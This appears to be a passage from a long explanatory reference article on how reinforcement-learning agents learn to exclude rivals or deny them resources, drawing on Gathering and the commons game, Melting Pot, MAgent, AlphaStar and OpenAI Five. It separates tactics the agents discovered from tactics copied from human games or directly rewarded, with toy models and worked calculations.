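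Hiders were building shelters from panels by round 4, after at most 20 games, and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10, after at most 50. One seeker whose first jump fell short moved the ramp closer and tried again. The corresponding figures for OpenAI's agents were 25 million and 100 million games, but *AgentGarten* warns against treating the comparison as a direct measure of efficiency, because OpenAI's agents had to learn everything from scratch. The hider acted before the seeker, as in the original game, so it had a chance to remove the ramp. *AgentGarten* describes hiders moving panels to block entrances and rebuild their cover, but doesn't describe any removing the ramp.

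## Removing rivals from shared food

Food-gathering games, unlike hide-and-seek, are usually general-sum, so driving a rival away helps an agent only if the agent then has more to eat. Two DeepMind experiments from 2017 examined when agents learn to drive rivals away. In one, two players shared apples that always grew back, and in the other, twelve players shared apples that could run out permanently.

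### Two players and one patch of apples

Gathering, by Leibo and colleagues, is a two-player game about collecting apples. Picking an apple earns 1 point, and the apple reappears after a fixed number of steps. Players can also fire a beam in a straight line. Two hits "tag" the rival, which removes it from the game for a set number of steps but earns no points.

Each agent saw a window of 16 by 21 squares and had eight actions, one of which fired the beam. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 games of 1,000 steps. Between runs, they varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a tagged agent stayed out. They measured aggression as the number of beam shots divided by the time both agents were in play.

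Excluding rivals emerged as a tactic during training. Agents became highly aggressive when apples were scarce or removals were long, and less so when apples were plentiful or removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often agents fired, they almost always fired more.

Leibo and colleagues then tested whether Gathering is a social dilemma. They took peaceful policies from agents trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive policies from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. They let these policies play each other in every combination, one game at a time, until the average scores settled. The result is an "empirical payoff matrix" with four entries:

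- R is the return to each of two peaceful players.
- P is the return to each of two aggressive players.
- T is the return to an aggressive player facing a peaceful one.
- S is the return to a peaceful player facing an aggressive one.

In a social dilemma, R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and players have a reason to be aggressive, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The berry field in the earlier example, with R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0, meets these conditions and has both greed and fear, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Most of the Gathering settings that turned out to be dilemmas were also prisoner's dilemmas.

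In Gathering, greed comes from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and collect every apple. Fear arises because a peaceful player does worse against an aggressive rival than another aggressive player would. Two aggressive players tend to tag each other in turn, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one spends time out of the game and never gets the patch to itself.

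The matrix treats a whole policy as a single choice made before the game. The agents never faced that choice, because they learned the value of each shot and each step separately. The policies in the matrix had also often been trained under different conditions from those of the test. So the matrix shows what a player would gain by swapping one policy for another, but it doesn't show that training will lead agents to the better policy.

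### When tagging pays

A toy model, made up for this reference and not taken from Leibo and colleagues, shows how scarcity and removal time could produce these results. Suppose food arrives at a rate of $f$ apples per step and an agent can collect at most $c$ per step. Two agents split the food equally, so each gets $\min(c, f/2)$ per step, while an agent on its own gets $\min(c, f)$. Tagging the rival takes $k$ steps, during which the agent collects nothing, and then keeps the rival out for $N$ steps. The gain from tagging is

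$$N\,[\min(c,f) - \min(c,f/2)] - k\,\min(c,f/2)$$

The table shows the gain in apples for $c = 1$, $N = 25$ and $k = 5$. The last two columns apply a discount at each step from the start of the chase.

| Apples arriving per step | Each agent's share | Collected when alone | Gain from tagging | Gain with discount factor 0.99 | Gain with discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +4 | +3.2 | +0.3 |
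| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1 | +7 | +5.5 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | −5 | −4.9 | −4.1 |

At 2 apples per step, both agents collect as fast as they can, so tagging only wastes five steps. Without discounting, tagging is worthwhile only below about 1.67 apples per step. A discount factor of 0.99 barely changes this limit, but a factor of 0.9 lowers it to about 1.14, because the agent loses apples first and gains the extra ones later. Removing a rival for longer increases the gain whenever an agent can collect more alone than with the rival present.

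This agrees with the experiment, in which more patient agents fired more, as did agents whose rivals were removed for longer, and agents had no reason to attack when apples were very plentiful.

The model fits the effect of scarcity less well. The gain from a tag peaks at 10 apples, when exactly 1 apple arrives per step, and shrinks as food becomes scarcer, but Leibo and colleagues found the most aggression where apples were scarce. One likely reason is that an agent with nothing to pick can chase its rival while it waits, giving up almost no apples. It also has more spare steps in which to fire, and the measure of aggression counted all shots, including any that missed. The rate of firing may therefore have risen with scarcity even if each successful tag brought in fewer apples.

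The toy model also leaves out the rival's response and the rival's losses. If the rival shoots back, an agent that would have gained from the chase can instead be out of the game for 25 steps. At 1.2 apples per step, the agent that tags its rival gains 7 apples, but the rival misses 0.6 apples on each of 25 steps, or 15 in total. Some of the food goes to waste because one agent cannot pick everything that grows.

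### Memory and network size

Leibo and colleagues also kept the game the same and changed the size of the store of recent experience that each agent learned from. Agents with a store of 1 million steps were less aggressive than agents with the usual 100,000. The researchers suggest that the extra experience of the other agent's policy was more useful for dodging the beam than for aiming it.

Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive. The proposed explanation is that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, which hardly depends on what the rival does. A small network can learn to gather apples but may be too limited to also learn to aim at rivals.

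Results from a second game, Wolfpack, make it less likely that larger networks simply favor conflict. Two "wolves" chase a prey, and when one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward. Catching the prey together earns more than catching it alone. Cooperating is harder than hunting alone, because the wolves must either meet before the hunt or have one wait beside the prey for the other. Larger networks hunted alone less often. In both games, larger networks showed more of the behavior that required closer attention to the other player.

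This explanation fits both results, but the experiment did not isolate it. A more direct test would use a beam that aims itself. If the explanation is right, small networks should then become about as aggressive as large ones. The explanation also implies that removing a rival was the harder rule to learn in Gathering, which matters for any claim that learning favors simple rules for controlling resources.

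More capable agents can also make scarcity worse without attacking each other. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied populations of AI agents that repeatedly decide whether to try to use a shared resource of limited capacity. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning and a greater variety of AI models both increased dangerous overload. Whether sophistication helped or harmed depended on the ratio of the resource's capacity to the number of agents. The harm came from crowding, so the parallel with Gathering is loose.

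### Twelve players and apples that can run out

In Gathering, an apple comes back whatever the agents do. Perolat and colleagues made regrowth depend on how many apples were left nearby. At each step, an empty spot regrows its apple with a probability set by the number of apples within a distance of 2 squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
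| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

An agent that reduces a patch from five apples to two makes each missing apple take about ten times as long to grow back. If it eats the last apple, none grow back in that patch until the next game. This makes keeping a rival out more valuable, because each apple the rival eats also slows the growth of future ones.

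Perolat and colleagues first trained a single agent alone on a small map. It learned to harvest apples at a sustainable rate and followed a nearly optimal route. They then put twelve deep Q-network agents on a larger map, where no single agent could remove all the apples but several together easily could. Each agent had a beam that removed any agent it hit for 25 steps. As in Gathering, a hit had no direct effect on anyone's reward.

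Training went through three phases. In the first, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, the agents wandered and ate whatever apples they came across. Tagging brought them no benefit, and they soon stopped doing it. Apples stayed plentiful throughout each game.

The tragedy phase began after about 900 games. By then the agents gathered apples so efficiently that together they stripped the map. At the worst point, the apples were gone about 500 steps into a game, and the agents collected fewer than half as many as they had when acting at random.

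Recovery began after about 1,500 games, in a phase that Perolat and colleagues call maturity. Agents learned that when apples were very scarce, tagging another agent left more apples for themselves. They then gradually began to tag when apples were less scarce. Although conflict kept increasing, the total harvest rose until it slightly exceeded its original level, and apples lasted through the whole game.

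The recovery came from having fewer agents in the game at once. Because each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, one successful hit every five steps keeps an average of five agents out. The other seven can then eat without exhausting the patches, even if no agent has learned restraint.

When Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment without the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the game, and the final level of sustainability was considerably lower. The two versions differed only in whether agents could tag, which supports the idea that tagging preserved the apples.

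### Who gains from exclusion

Perolat and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram to see how tagging affected the players' incentives. It plots the average returns of taggers and non-taggers against the number of non-taggers. After 3,000 games of training, taggers earned more than non-taggers whatever the others did, so each player does best by tagging, and the only stable outcome is for all twelve to tag.

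The group's average return was highest with seven non-taggers and five taggers, so the group did better with some tagging than with none or with everyone tagging. In the berry field, by contrast, two agents that both guarded gained nothing as a pair. Some exclusion can help a group when food grows back only if enough of it remains, but individual incentives lead agents to exclude others more than is best for the group.

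The diagram also shows that with more than five non-taggers already present, turning one more tagger into a non-tagger raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the other non-taggers. The taggers presumably gained an easier target, while the non-taggers had another competitor for the apples they could reach. After only 500 games, one more non-tagger had lowered everyone's returns.

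On the open map, tagging reduced the number of agents but gave none of them a territory. Perolat and colleagues tested whether an agent would learn to hold one by giving the beam to only one of the twelve agents. The armed agent learned to stay in a smaller part of the map and drive the others out of it. It harvested this area sustainably and collected more apples than the unarmed agents, which generally exhausted the rest of the map.

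The designers supplied the means of control, as with the lock in hide-and-seek. The armed agent kept others out of its territory but did not hoard the food there, which supports the point that a sole owner has a reason to let food regrow. Only the apples in that territory benefited, however, and eleven agents were left with an exhausted commons.

In another experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, but walls divided the apples into four regions. Perolat and colleagues compared regions with a single entrance, regions with two additional entrances, and a map without interior walls, keeping the number and arrangement of apples the same. Returns were most unequal where each region had a single entrance, which one agent could guard.

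The study measured inequality with a score based on the Gini coefficient. The score is 1 when all agents collect the same amount, and would be 1/12, or about 0.08, if one of the twelve collected everything. On the single-entrance map, the first agent to learn how to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time, though its lead eventually disappeared. On another map, where apples grew faster in one region because they were denser there, the lead was permanent. On the maps that were harder to defend, learning first gave no such advantage.

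An early lead can also fix roles when food is not at stake. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two deep Q-network agents to cross a grid without colliding. Although the starting positions were symmetrical, one agent always learned to go straight ahead and the other to wait or step aside. The agent that happened to reach its goal first took the direct route, and the other learned to give way because a collision brought both a large penalty. A similar process may have protected the first agent to guard a region, since the agents outside could learn that approaching the entrance got them tagged.

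People have also divided shared resources into territories, and Perolat and colleagues cite examples from lobster fisheries and from laboratory experiments with a similar game. Participants in such experiments could fine each other, whereas the agents' beam affected only who could reach the food. The agents also could not bargain or appeal to an authority. They still formed territories, which shows that trial-and-error learning can be enough to produce them, although people may arrive at them differently.

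### Attacks over food in MAgent

*MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017), another platform, includes a gathering game with much larger numbers of agents, which can eat food or kill one another. After training, the agents rushed to the food, but when two came close together, they tried to kill each other. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as competition for a limited resource, but do not state whether an attack itself earned a reward.

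A maintained version of the game, documented by the Farama Foundation, does not reward killing. By default, agents lose 0.1 for each attack and 1 for dying, and gain 0.5 for attacking food. If the 2017 version used similar rewards, its agents were not rewarded for killing either. The defaults could have changed since then, so the original result is weaker evidence of an emergent tactic than the result from Gathering.

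In the maintained version, too, agents may attack each other for reasons other than monopolizing food. Agents eat by attacking, and food takes five attacks to break down, so a policy that learns to attack whatever is next to it will sometimes hit other agents. A single attack kills an agent, so striking first can also avoid the penalty for dying. As with the crowbar, giving each agent its own supply of food would help distinguish these explanations.

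### Does tagging reliably save the commons?

Later work has often reproduced the tragedy phase, but has reproduced the recovery less reliably. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, trained deep Q-network agents on the commons game and reproduced both the fall and the later recovery. But they describe the mature agents as learning to avoid overharvesting, so their replication supports the three phases more clearly than it supports tagging as the cause of the recovery.

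When Caftory and colleagues trained agents with PPO on the same reward, the agents never recovered from overharvesting, even with prolonged training and different training settings. Caftory and colleagues suggest this is because PPO learns only from recent play. Once every agent is greedy, recent games contain few healthy patches to learn from, whereas a deep Q-network's stored experience may still include games from before the collapse. Caftory and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the store.

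The difference between the algorithms cannot be the whole explanation. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) trained ten deep Q-network agents in Harvest, a version of the commons game, for 10,000 games of 1,000 steps each. The average harvest peaked at about 67 apples per agent early in training, then fell to about 50, and the paper reports no recovery. In the original experiment, recovery began after about 1,500 games.

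Over the same period, the average step at which agents collected their apples fell from about 480 to about 260. Picking at a steady rate throughout a game would give an average of about 500. An average of 260 would result if agents picked steadily and ran out of apples at about step 520, close to when the apples ran out in the tragedy phase that Perolat and colleagues describe.

These agents had a beam and spent more time tagged out than the agents in Wu and Silva's other experiments, so a lack of conflict does not explain why there was no recovery. Tagging saves the apples only if it keeps enough rivals away at the right times. The two experiments differed in the number of agents and in network design, among other things, and it isn't clear which difference mattered.

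In Wu and Silva's other experiments, the agents also received a reward for having a good reputation. An agent lost reputation if others saw it take one of the last two apples in view or fire at an agent in good standing. Firing at an agent with a bad reputation carried no penalty. All these groups collected more than 110 apples per agent, over twice the final harvest of the agents without reputations.

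The harvest was largest when every agent shared its opinions with the whole population. Agents in this group also aimed their beams most consistently at those with bad reputations, and returns were less equal than in the group without reputations. Wu and Silva suggest that a bad reputation known to everyone exposed an agent to repeated removal. Here too, exclusion may have helped preserve the apples while concentrating them among fewer agents. But the designers rewarded restraint and decided which attacks were acceptable, so this was not an emergent solution in the sense used here.

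More training has not reliably produced restraint either. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a set of DeepMind test games, including an open commons. For comparison, some agents trained directly on the test situations for up to a billion steps, 25 times as many as in Gathering. Even these agents did not always achieve the best scores in the open commons, which the study attributes to selfish reward maximization.

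*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) reports that self-interested agents trained with an actor-critic method related to PPO did not harvest the open commons sustainably. At low densities, apples in this version grow back two to ten times more slowly than in the original, which makes mistakes harder to repair. The paper also explains that rivals give an agent a reason to finish off a patch. An agent on its own gains nothing by taking the last apple, except near the end of a game, but when rivals are nearby, one of them may eat the apple it leaves.

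In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), a small language model tuned for Melting Pot's commons showed partial restraint. It kept an average of about 2.5 of the six patches alive through step 400, while the untuned version exhausted all six by about step 200.

### Rooms, partners and painted walls

Melting Pot also includes versions of the commons with rooms that agents can defend. In one, a single player can guard the only entrance to a room full of apples. A player who keeps the others out can learn to harvest sustainably, which is easier for one player than for several. Agapiou and colleagues treat keeping others out as the best available solution when designing their tests. Agents could in principle take turns in the room and share the apples more equally, but Agapiou and colleagues had never seen agents learn this on their own.

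This supports the earlier finding that walls favor exclusion, but it is weaker evidence about whether exclusion is the only good solution. The Melting Pot score is the average return of the agents under test, regardless of how equally they share, so turn-taking would score no higher than exclusion if the total harvest were the same.

Another room has two entrances and needs two defenders. Each must guard its own side and rely on the other not to overharvest. Agapiou and colleagues trained some of the partners for this test with a large penalty for crossing the middle of the room. These partners kept to their own sides because of that penalty, so their behavior is not evidence that agents develop such borders on their own.

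Melting Pot's Territory games are less suitable for studying emergent exclusion because they reward ownership directly. Players paint walls in their own color. If nobody repaints a wall for 25 steps, the paint dries and the wall begins to give its owner rewards at random, averaging 0.01 per step. Claiming another wall therefore raises a player's expected reward even if no rival is nearby.

Two hits with a beam permanently remove a player and return all its walls to the unclaimed state. Two hits also permanently destroy a wall. Removing a player can be exclusion, because the attacker can claim the vacant walls. Destroying a wall could be denial, since nobody can collect from it afterwards, but a player might also do it to open a path into a neighbor's room. In a version where players start in separate rooms, they could keep to their own walls, but an agent that invades another room leaves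 its own walls undefended, which can draw in more neighbors and widen the conflict.

Agapiou and colleagues trained especially aggressive opponents for these games. The opponents earned only the normal reward, but during training they had to learn to deal with other agents that received an extra reward for firing the beam. The opponents' aggression therefore falls between an emergent tactic and a directly rewarded one.

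*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the version with separate rooms. Its hand-designed reward gives +1 to the first player to make a sole claim and −1 to the opponent, which makes the task a zero-sum race to claim a resource. The task can show how well an agent learns to win the race, but not whether exclusion would emerge without a direct reward for it.

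Agents can also divide a territory without removing anyone. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), language models wrote programs to play Gathering with ten agents, then revised them after receiving the results. When the models were given only the average reward, they wrote elaborate combat routines. When they were also given measures such as equality and peace, they wrote programs that assigned each agent the area closest to it and never fired. The whole group's average harvest was nearly the same in both cases, at 4.58 and 4.59 apples per step with one model, and 3.47 and 3.53 with the other.

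All ten agents ran the same program, and the models' task was to increase the average reward. An agent that removed a rival was therefore removing a copy of itself, and its own gain counted only as part of the average. The peaceful division shows that agents in Gathering can get a large harvest without attacks, but separate, self-interested learners might not keep to such a division.

Some of the Territory tests closely resemble the absent-rival test. In one, a trained agent joins a group of players that never move, claim a wall or fire, so it gains nothing by removing them. If it tagged them anyway, the standard score would show only a lower return, so researchers would also have to count its shots to detect this.

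## Which StarCraft II and Dota 2 tactics were invented, copied or rewarded

The agents in hide-and-seek and the apple games started from random behavior and had simple rewards. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, and OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota 2 program, played commercial games in which people had spent years working out how to starve an opponent of resources. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, and OpenAI Five got extra reward for about twenty intermediate results. So when either program attacked an opponent's economy, the idea may have come from human players or from the designers.

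An agent can discover a tactic, copy it from people, or learn it because the designers reward it directly. Copying is likely if the tactic appears both in the human games and in the play of an agent trained only to imitate them. Designers rewarded a tactic directly if it is in the reward function, although the agent might have learned it without that reward. Discovery is the hardest to show because it requires ruling out the other two. Only discovered tactics count as emergent here.

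A tactic can also have more than one of these origins. An agent may learn a tactic that people use occasionally by imitating them, then use it much more often as training continues because it wins games. In that case, training has amplified an existing tactic rather than invented a new one.

### Workers and raids in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, each player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, buildings and fighting units. A player who loses every building loses the game. Workers can also build a second base, which brings in more resources in the long run but leaves a player who builds it early more open to attack.

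Once a base is nearly full of workers, or saturated, each new worker adds less income than earlier ones, and at the mining cap a new worker adds none. Suppose, for illustration, that the first 16 workers each collect 60 minerals per minute, the next 8 each collect 20, and any beyond 24 collect nothing. A worker costs 50 minerals.

DeepMind's post *AlphaStar* (January 2019) describes a first version of the StarCraft II agent, which played only one of the game's three races, the Protoss, on one map. DeepMind trained it for 14 days in a "league" of agents that played each other. New agents branched off from existing ones, and frozen copies of the older agents stayed in the league as opponents.

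Early in the league, the agents favored quick, risky attacks, but they dropped these as training went on. DeepMind's two examples of what replaced them are "gaining economic strength by over-extending a base with more workers" and sacrificing two Oracles (flying units that kill workers quickly) to disrupt the opponent's workers and economy.

AlphaStar beat two professional players, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. PCGamesN reported that it built unusually large numbers of Probes, the Protoss workers, in the games against TLO. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, told GamesBeat that "oversaturating probes" might challenge some of the accepted wisdom among top players.

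### Hoard, investment or insurance

The surplus test compares what the last worker adds with what it costs. With the numbers above, a 17th worker earns back its 50 minerals in two and a half minutes, so it is an ordinary investment unless the game is about to end or the minerals are needed elsewhere. A 25th worker earns nothing and is useful only as a replacement or at another base.

Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who had followed professional StarCraft, wrote that AlphaStar never paused worker production, even when this delayed its second base. He added that human players had massed workers before, but often stopped short of the mining cap because each extra worker added less income. If AlphaStar stopped at about the cap, most of its extra workers were still adding income and were not a hoard.

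The delay probably did the most harm. In the example, eight workers added to a base that already has 16 collect a total of 160 minerals per minute, while at a new base they would collect 480. But workers built early can move to the new base once it is ready, so some of the apparent excess may have been built in advance.

Irpan also pointed out that extra workers provide redundancy against raids. Suppose a raid kills eight workers and the base replaces them one at a time, every 12 seconds. The base loses 7.2 worker-minutes of mining. If it had 16 workers, all mining at the full rate, it loses 432 minerals of income and spends another 400 on replacements, for a total of 832. If it had 24, the 16 survivors can all mine at the full rate, so the base loses only the slower mining of the extra eight, which is 144 minerals, and the total falls to 544.

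Extra workers can therefore change whether raiding is worthwhile. If two Oracles cost the equivalent of 600 minerals and die in the raid, the attacker comes out 232 ahead against the smaller workforce but 56 behind against the larger one. This comparison counts only resources, and the chance of winning is what ultimately matters, but it shows how raids and large workforces could have developed together in the league, as ramp use and ramp locking did in hide-and-seek. DeepMind lists the two tactics side by side but does not say that one arose in response to the other.

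The raid is denial, since the attacker gives up two units and gets nothing it can use. The extra workers may be insurance against raids, but DeepMind describes them as a source of economic strength, which would make them useful even against an opponent that never raids. Researchers could test these explanations by training one league with raids and one without, then comparing how many workers the agents build.

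### Did professionals take it up?

Soon after the matches, Irpan thought it too early to say whether people should copy AlphaStar's strategies. The later evidence is informal. At the end of 2020, a commenter on an online forum wrote that 1,003 games had been played in the GSL, a leading South Korean tournament, since AlphaStar's demonstration. The commenter knew of none in which a professional had overbuilt workers as protection against raids. In the few games with too many workers, the player had a different reason, such as preparing to move them to a new base. The commenter also wrote that professionals had come to think AlphaStar was wrong.

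This is one person's recollection, and it does not cleanly separate the two purposes, since a player might build extra workers for both income and safety. Even if the count is right, the habit may have suited AlphaStar better than it suits people. AlphaStar learned against other agents, which may have raided more often or more effectively than human opponents. It also controlled its fighting units with unusual precision, so a slower expansion may have hurt it less.

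Professionals' adoption of the tactic is weak evidence of whether the agent invented or copied it, because an agent can invent a bad tactic or copy a good one.

### What AlphaStar took from human games

DeepMind began training the January agents by having a network imitate anonymized human games. This network already beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95 per cent of the time, and the league started from copies of it. People had massed workers before, so the agents could have learned at least the beginnings of the tactic by imitation.

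During league training, however, the agents started with rushes and later moved to larger workforces. Imitation alone doesn't obviously explain this shift, so playing to win seems to have made larger workforces more common. But the post gives no count of workers before and after league training, so the size of the change is unknown.

Direct reward is also hard to rule out for the January system. DeepMind gave each agent its own learning objective to keep the league varied. Some agents had to beat one particular competitor, and an agent could also have an incentive to build more of a certain unit. The post doesn't list these incentives, but if one of them favored Oracles, the designers would have directly rewarded part of the raid.

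A later version of AlphaStar is better documented. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe it in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, and call the January version preliminary. The later version played all three races, saw the map through a movable camera as people do, and faced tighter limits on how fast it could act. Its league trained for 44 days, and it finished above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. Its training details cannot be assumed to apply to the January matches.

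Human play influenced the later system. Its agents first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth, then 16,000 games won by much stronger players. Throughout the later stage, training penalized them whenever their action probabilities departed from those of the network trained to imitate humans.

Third, the main agents sometimes got "pseudo-rewards" for following a strategy taken from a human game. The strategy consisted of the order of the first 20 units and buildings, and a record of what had been present during the game. Each type of pseudo-reward was active 25 per cent of the time. An agent following a game that contained an Oracle could earn extra reward for building one. A record of which units were present would do less to encourage extra workers, because every game has workers.

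The penalty for unusual play makes it easier to amplify a human tactic than to invent one. Suppose that in some situation people build another worker 20 per cent of the time, and an agent raises this to 60 per cent. A standard measure of the difference, with $\pi$ for the agent's probabilities and $\pi_h$ for the human ones, is

$$D = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_h(a)}$$

Here $D$ is about 0.38. If people did the same thing only once in 10,000 times, $D$ would be about 4.85, nearly 13 times as large. Swapping $\pi$ and $\pi_h$ reduces the two values to 0.33 and 0.92, but the second is still larger. An agent can still learn a tactic that people hardly ever use if the tactic wins enough extra games to outweigh the penalty.

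Apart from these influences, the later agents received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discounting. Killing a worker or collecting minerals brought no reward in itself, so a raid in the third minute could gain credit only by making a win more likely. If such an agent raids workers more often than the imitating network does, that would be good evidence that the reward for winning had reinforced the tactic.

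Vinyals and colleagues chart how the mix of units changed during training, but they leave out workers to make the chart easier to read, so it doesn't show whether the surplus of workers appeared again. The agents played against members of the public without any assigned strategy, and others could count the workers in the recordings of those games that the researchers released.

The clearest way to show that AlphaStar invented a tactic would be to train it without human games. Vinyals and colleagues tried this in a simplified setting with one map and one race. The agent trained without human data reached a rating of 149, on a scale where a player that never acts gets 0 and the game's easiest built-in opponent, "Very Easy", gets 418. Imitation alone reached 936, and the full use of human data reached 1,540. The agent without human data was too weak to show whether good players would invent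 worker raids.

*AlphaStar* (2019), a second DeepMind post, published in October, also concluded that a system would have almost no chance of developing successful strategies in such a complex game without prior knowledge. Building extra workers is therefore best described as a known human practice that league training probably amplified. The Oracle raids may have the same origin, but the evidence for this is even weaker.

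### Gold and denial in Dota 2

OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, did not learn by imitating people. In the game, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base, and each player controls one "hero". Weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march in streams from each base towards the other. A hero that lands the killing blow on an enemy creep, called a last hit, earns gold, which buys items that make the hero stronger.

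A player can also kill a creep on their own side just before an enemy does. Players call this "denying" because it deprives the enemy of the creep's gold and some of its experience points. It is also denial in the sense used here.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the rewards used to train the final system, which beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. A few are enough to show how the system treated resources:

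| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | The hero that gains it |
| Each unit of experience gained | 0.002 | The hero that gains it |
| Last hit | −0.16 | The hero that makes it |
| Deny | 0.15 | The hero that makes it |

Agents are still rewarded for a last hit despite its negative number, because the gold and experience from the kill already bring a large reward. The adjustment reduces the total to about 0.4. Denying has its own bonus. The designers chose these rewards from their knowledge of the game, so the agents didn't have to discover that denying was useful.

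### Why subtraction pays for denial

Even without the bonus, the reward would have paid for denying. Berner and colleagues subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. If $\rho_i$ is what hero $i$ earns from the list of rewards, and $j$ runs over the enemies, the hero's adjusted reward is

$$r_i = \rho_i - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\rho_j$$

An enemy's last hit, worth about 0.4, therefore lowers the reward of each of the five heroes by 0.08, or 0.4 for the team. If a hero denies a creep that an enemy was certain to kill, and the enemy gets nothing from it, the team gains the 0.15 bonus and avoids the 0.4 loss, for a total of 0.55. The total would be somewhat lower in the real game, where the enemy still gets some experience. In this example, nearly three quarters of the reward for denying comes from the subtraction, so denying would still have been rewarded without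 the bonus and would not have been an emergent tactic.

The balance between the two rewards also changed during training. A setting called team spirit controlled how much the heroes shared their rewards, and OpenAI raised it from 0.3 to 1 for the final system. With no sharing, the hero that denied the creep would gain 0.23, including 0.08 from the subtraction. With full sharing, every hero on the team gains 0.11, still including 0.08 from the subtraction.

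Hide-and-seek was also zero-sum, but locking a ramp was rewarded only if it later helped the agents hide. OpenAI Five's zero-sum reward included gold itself, so when an enemy failed to collect gold, a hero's reward was immediately higher than it would otherwise have been, whether or not that gold affected the result of the game.

In a post about an earlier version of the system, OpenAI (2018) explained that the subtraction kept the agents from finding "positive-sum situations". Without it, both teams could have earned reward by gathering gold in peace, even though only one of them could win. The subtraction meant that when one team earned reward for gathering gold, the other team's reward fell.

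Berner and colleagues also reduced all rewards except the one for winning as the game went on, multiplying them by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play. Heroes grow far stronger late in a game and collect rewards faster, so learning would otherwise have concentrated on the late game. The reduction kept early income, and the chance to deny it, important in training.

### Tactics that were not on the list

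Some of OpenAI Five's other tactics had no reward of their own. After several days of training, the 2018 version consistently tried to steal the opponents' bounty runes, which are pickups that give gold. The agents did not copy this tactic, because they started with random parameters and had no human games to imitate. It was still rewarded indirectly, through the gold. If a hero takes 100 gold that an enemy would otherwise have collected, it receives a reward of 0.6 for the gold, and its team avoids a loss of another 0.6. Rune stealing is therefore both exclusion and denial, and the two are rewarded equally in this example.

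The same version often gave up its own "safe lane", the route where its heroes could most easily gather gold, in exchange for control of the enemy's. This moved the fighting to the side the opponents found harder to defend. Professionals had settled on the same strategy in the preceding few years. Blitz, a former professional and commentator, said he had learned it from a professional team only after eight years of play.

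The agents found the exchange of lanes for themselves, even though there was a human precedent. It is harder to say how much their training steered them towards it. The reward had no term for exchanging lanes, but it included gold and covered much of what the exchange achieved. The designers also assigned heroes to lanes at random in training and penalized them for leaving before a randomly chosen time in the game. They did this to encourage exploration, but Berner and colleagues later found that it had provided little benefit.

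OpenAI's Dota 2 agents learned creep blocking both as a rewarded tactic and as an emergent one. In creep blocking, a hero stands in front of its own creeps to slow them, so that they meet the enemy's creeps closer to home. The hero can then collect gold more safely, while the opponent has to come further forward to do so. OpenAI gave its earlier one-against-one system a special reward for creep blocking. Later, a team member left a two-against-two system training while on vacation, and it learned to creep block without such a reward.

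The two-against-two result came from a single unplanned run, and OpenAI does not say how often the agents blocked or how much it helped. Other rewards, such as those for last hits, may also have encouraged the blocking. The blocking still meets the definition of an emergent tactic. The result also shows that agents given a direct reward for a tactic might have learned it without that reward.

### Training with reward for winning only

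The simplest test of whether the reward list produced a tactic is to remove the list. OpenAI started with one-against-one games, rewarding the agent based only on whether it won or lost. The agent learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress stalled for a while partway through training. It reached a skill rating of 70, about the level of a semi-professional, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best one-against-one system.

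Berner and colleagues later ran a small version of the same test with full teams. They extended the time horizon for rewards from 180 seconds to an hour so that the result of the game could influence early actions. The agents reached a skill rating of 155, well above a scripted opponent's rating of about 100. A gap of 8.3 points means the higher-rated side wins about 80 per cent of games. The agents could therefore learn to play competently without the detailed rewards, although they learned much faster with them.

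The agents trained only to win played less effectively at the start of the game but learned to coordinate fights near the end. Last hits and denies matter most at the start, so these agents may have denied less than the others. The results of neither test include how often the agents denied creeps, and this can't be inferred from the skill ratings, because an agent could reach a rating of 155 by fighting well without ever denying.

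A more decisive experiment would start from random play, reward only the final result, and count denies or worker kills throughout training. It would also need a comparison game in which destroying the resource does not affect the opponent, for example because the opponent receives a fixed income. If the agents denied resources in the ordinary game but not in the comparison game, neither copying nor direct reward could explain the behavior. Each program meets only part of this design. The later AlphaStar had a reward for winning but depended on human games, and OpenAI Five, which used no human games, depended on a detailed reward.

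### Spending instead of saving

OpenAI Five showed little sign of hoarding. According to Berner and colleagues, it tended to use up resources more readily than people do and was quicker to use abilities with long recharge times. Human players often hold these back in case a better opportunity comes along.

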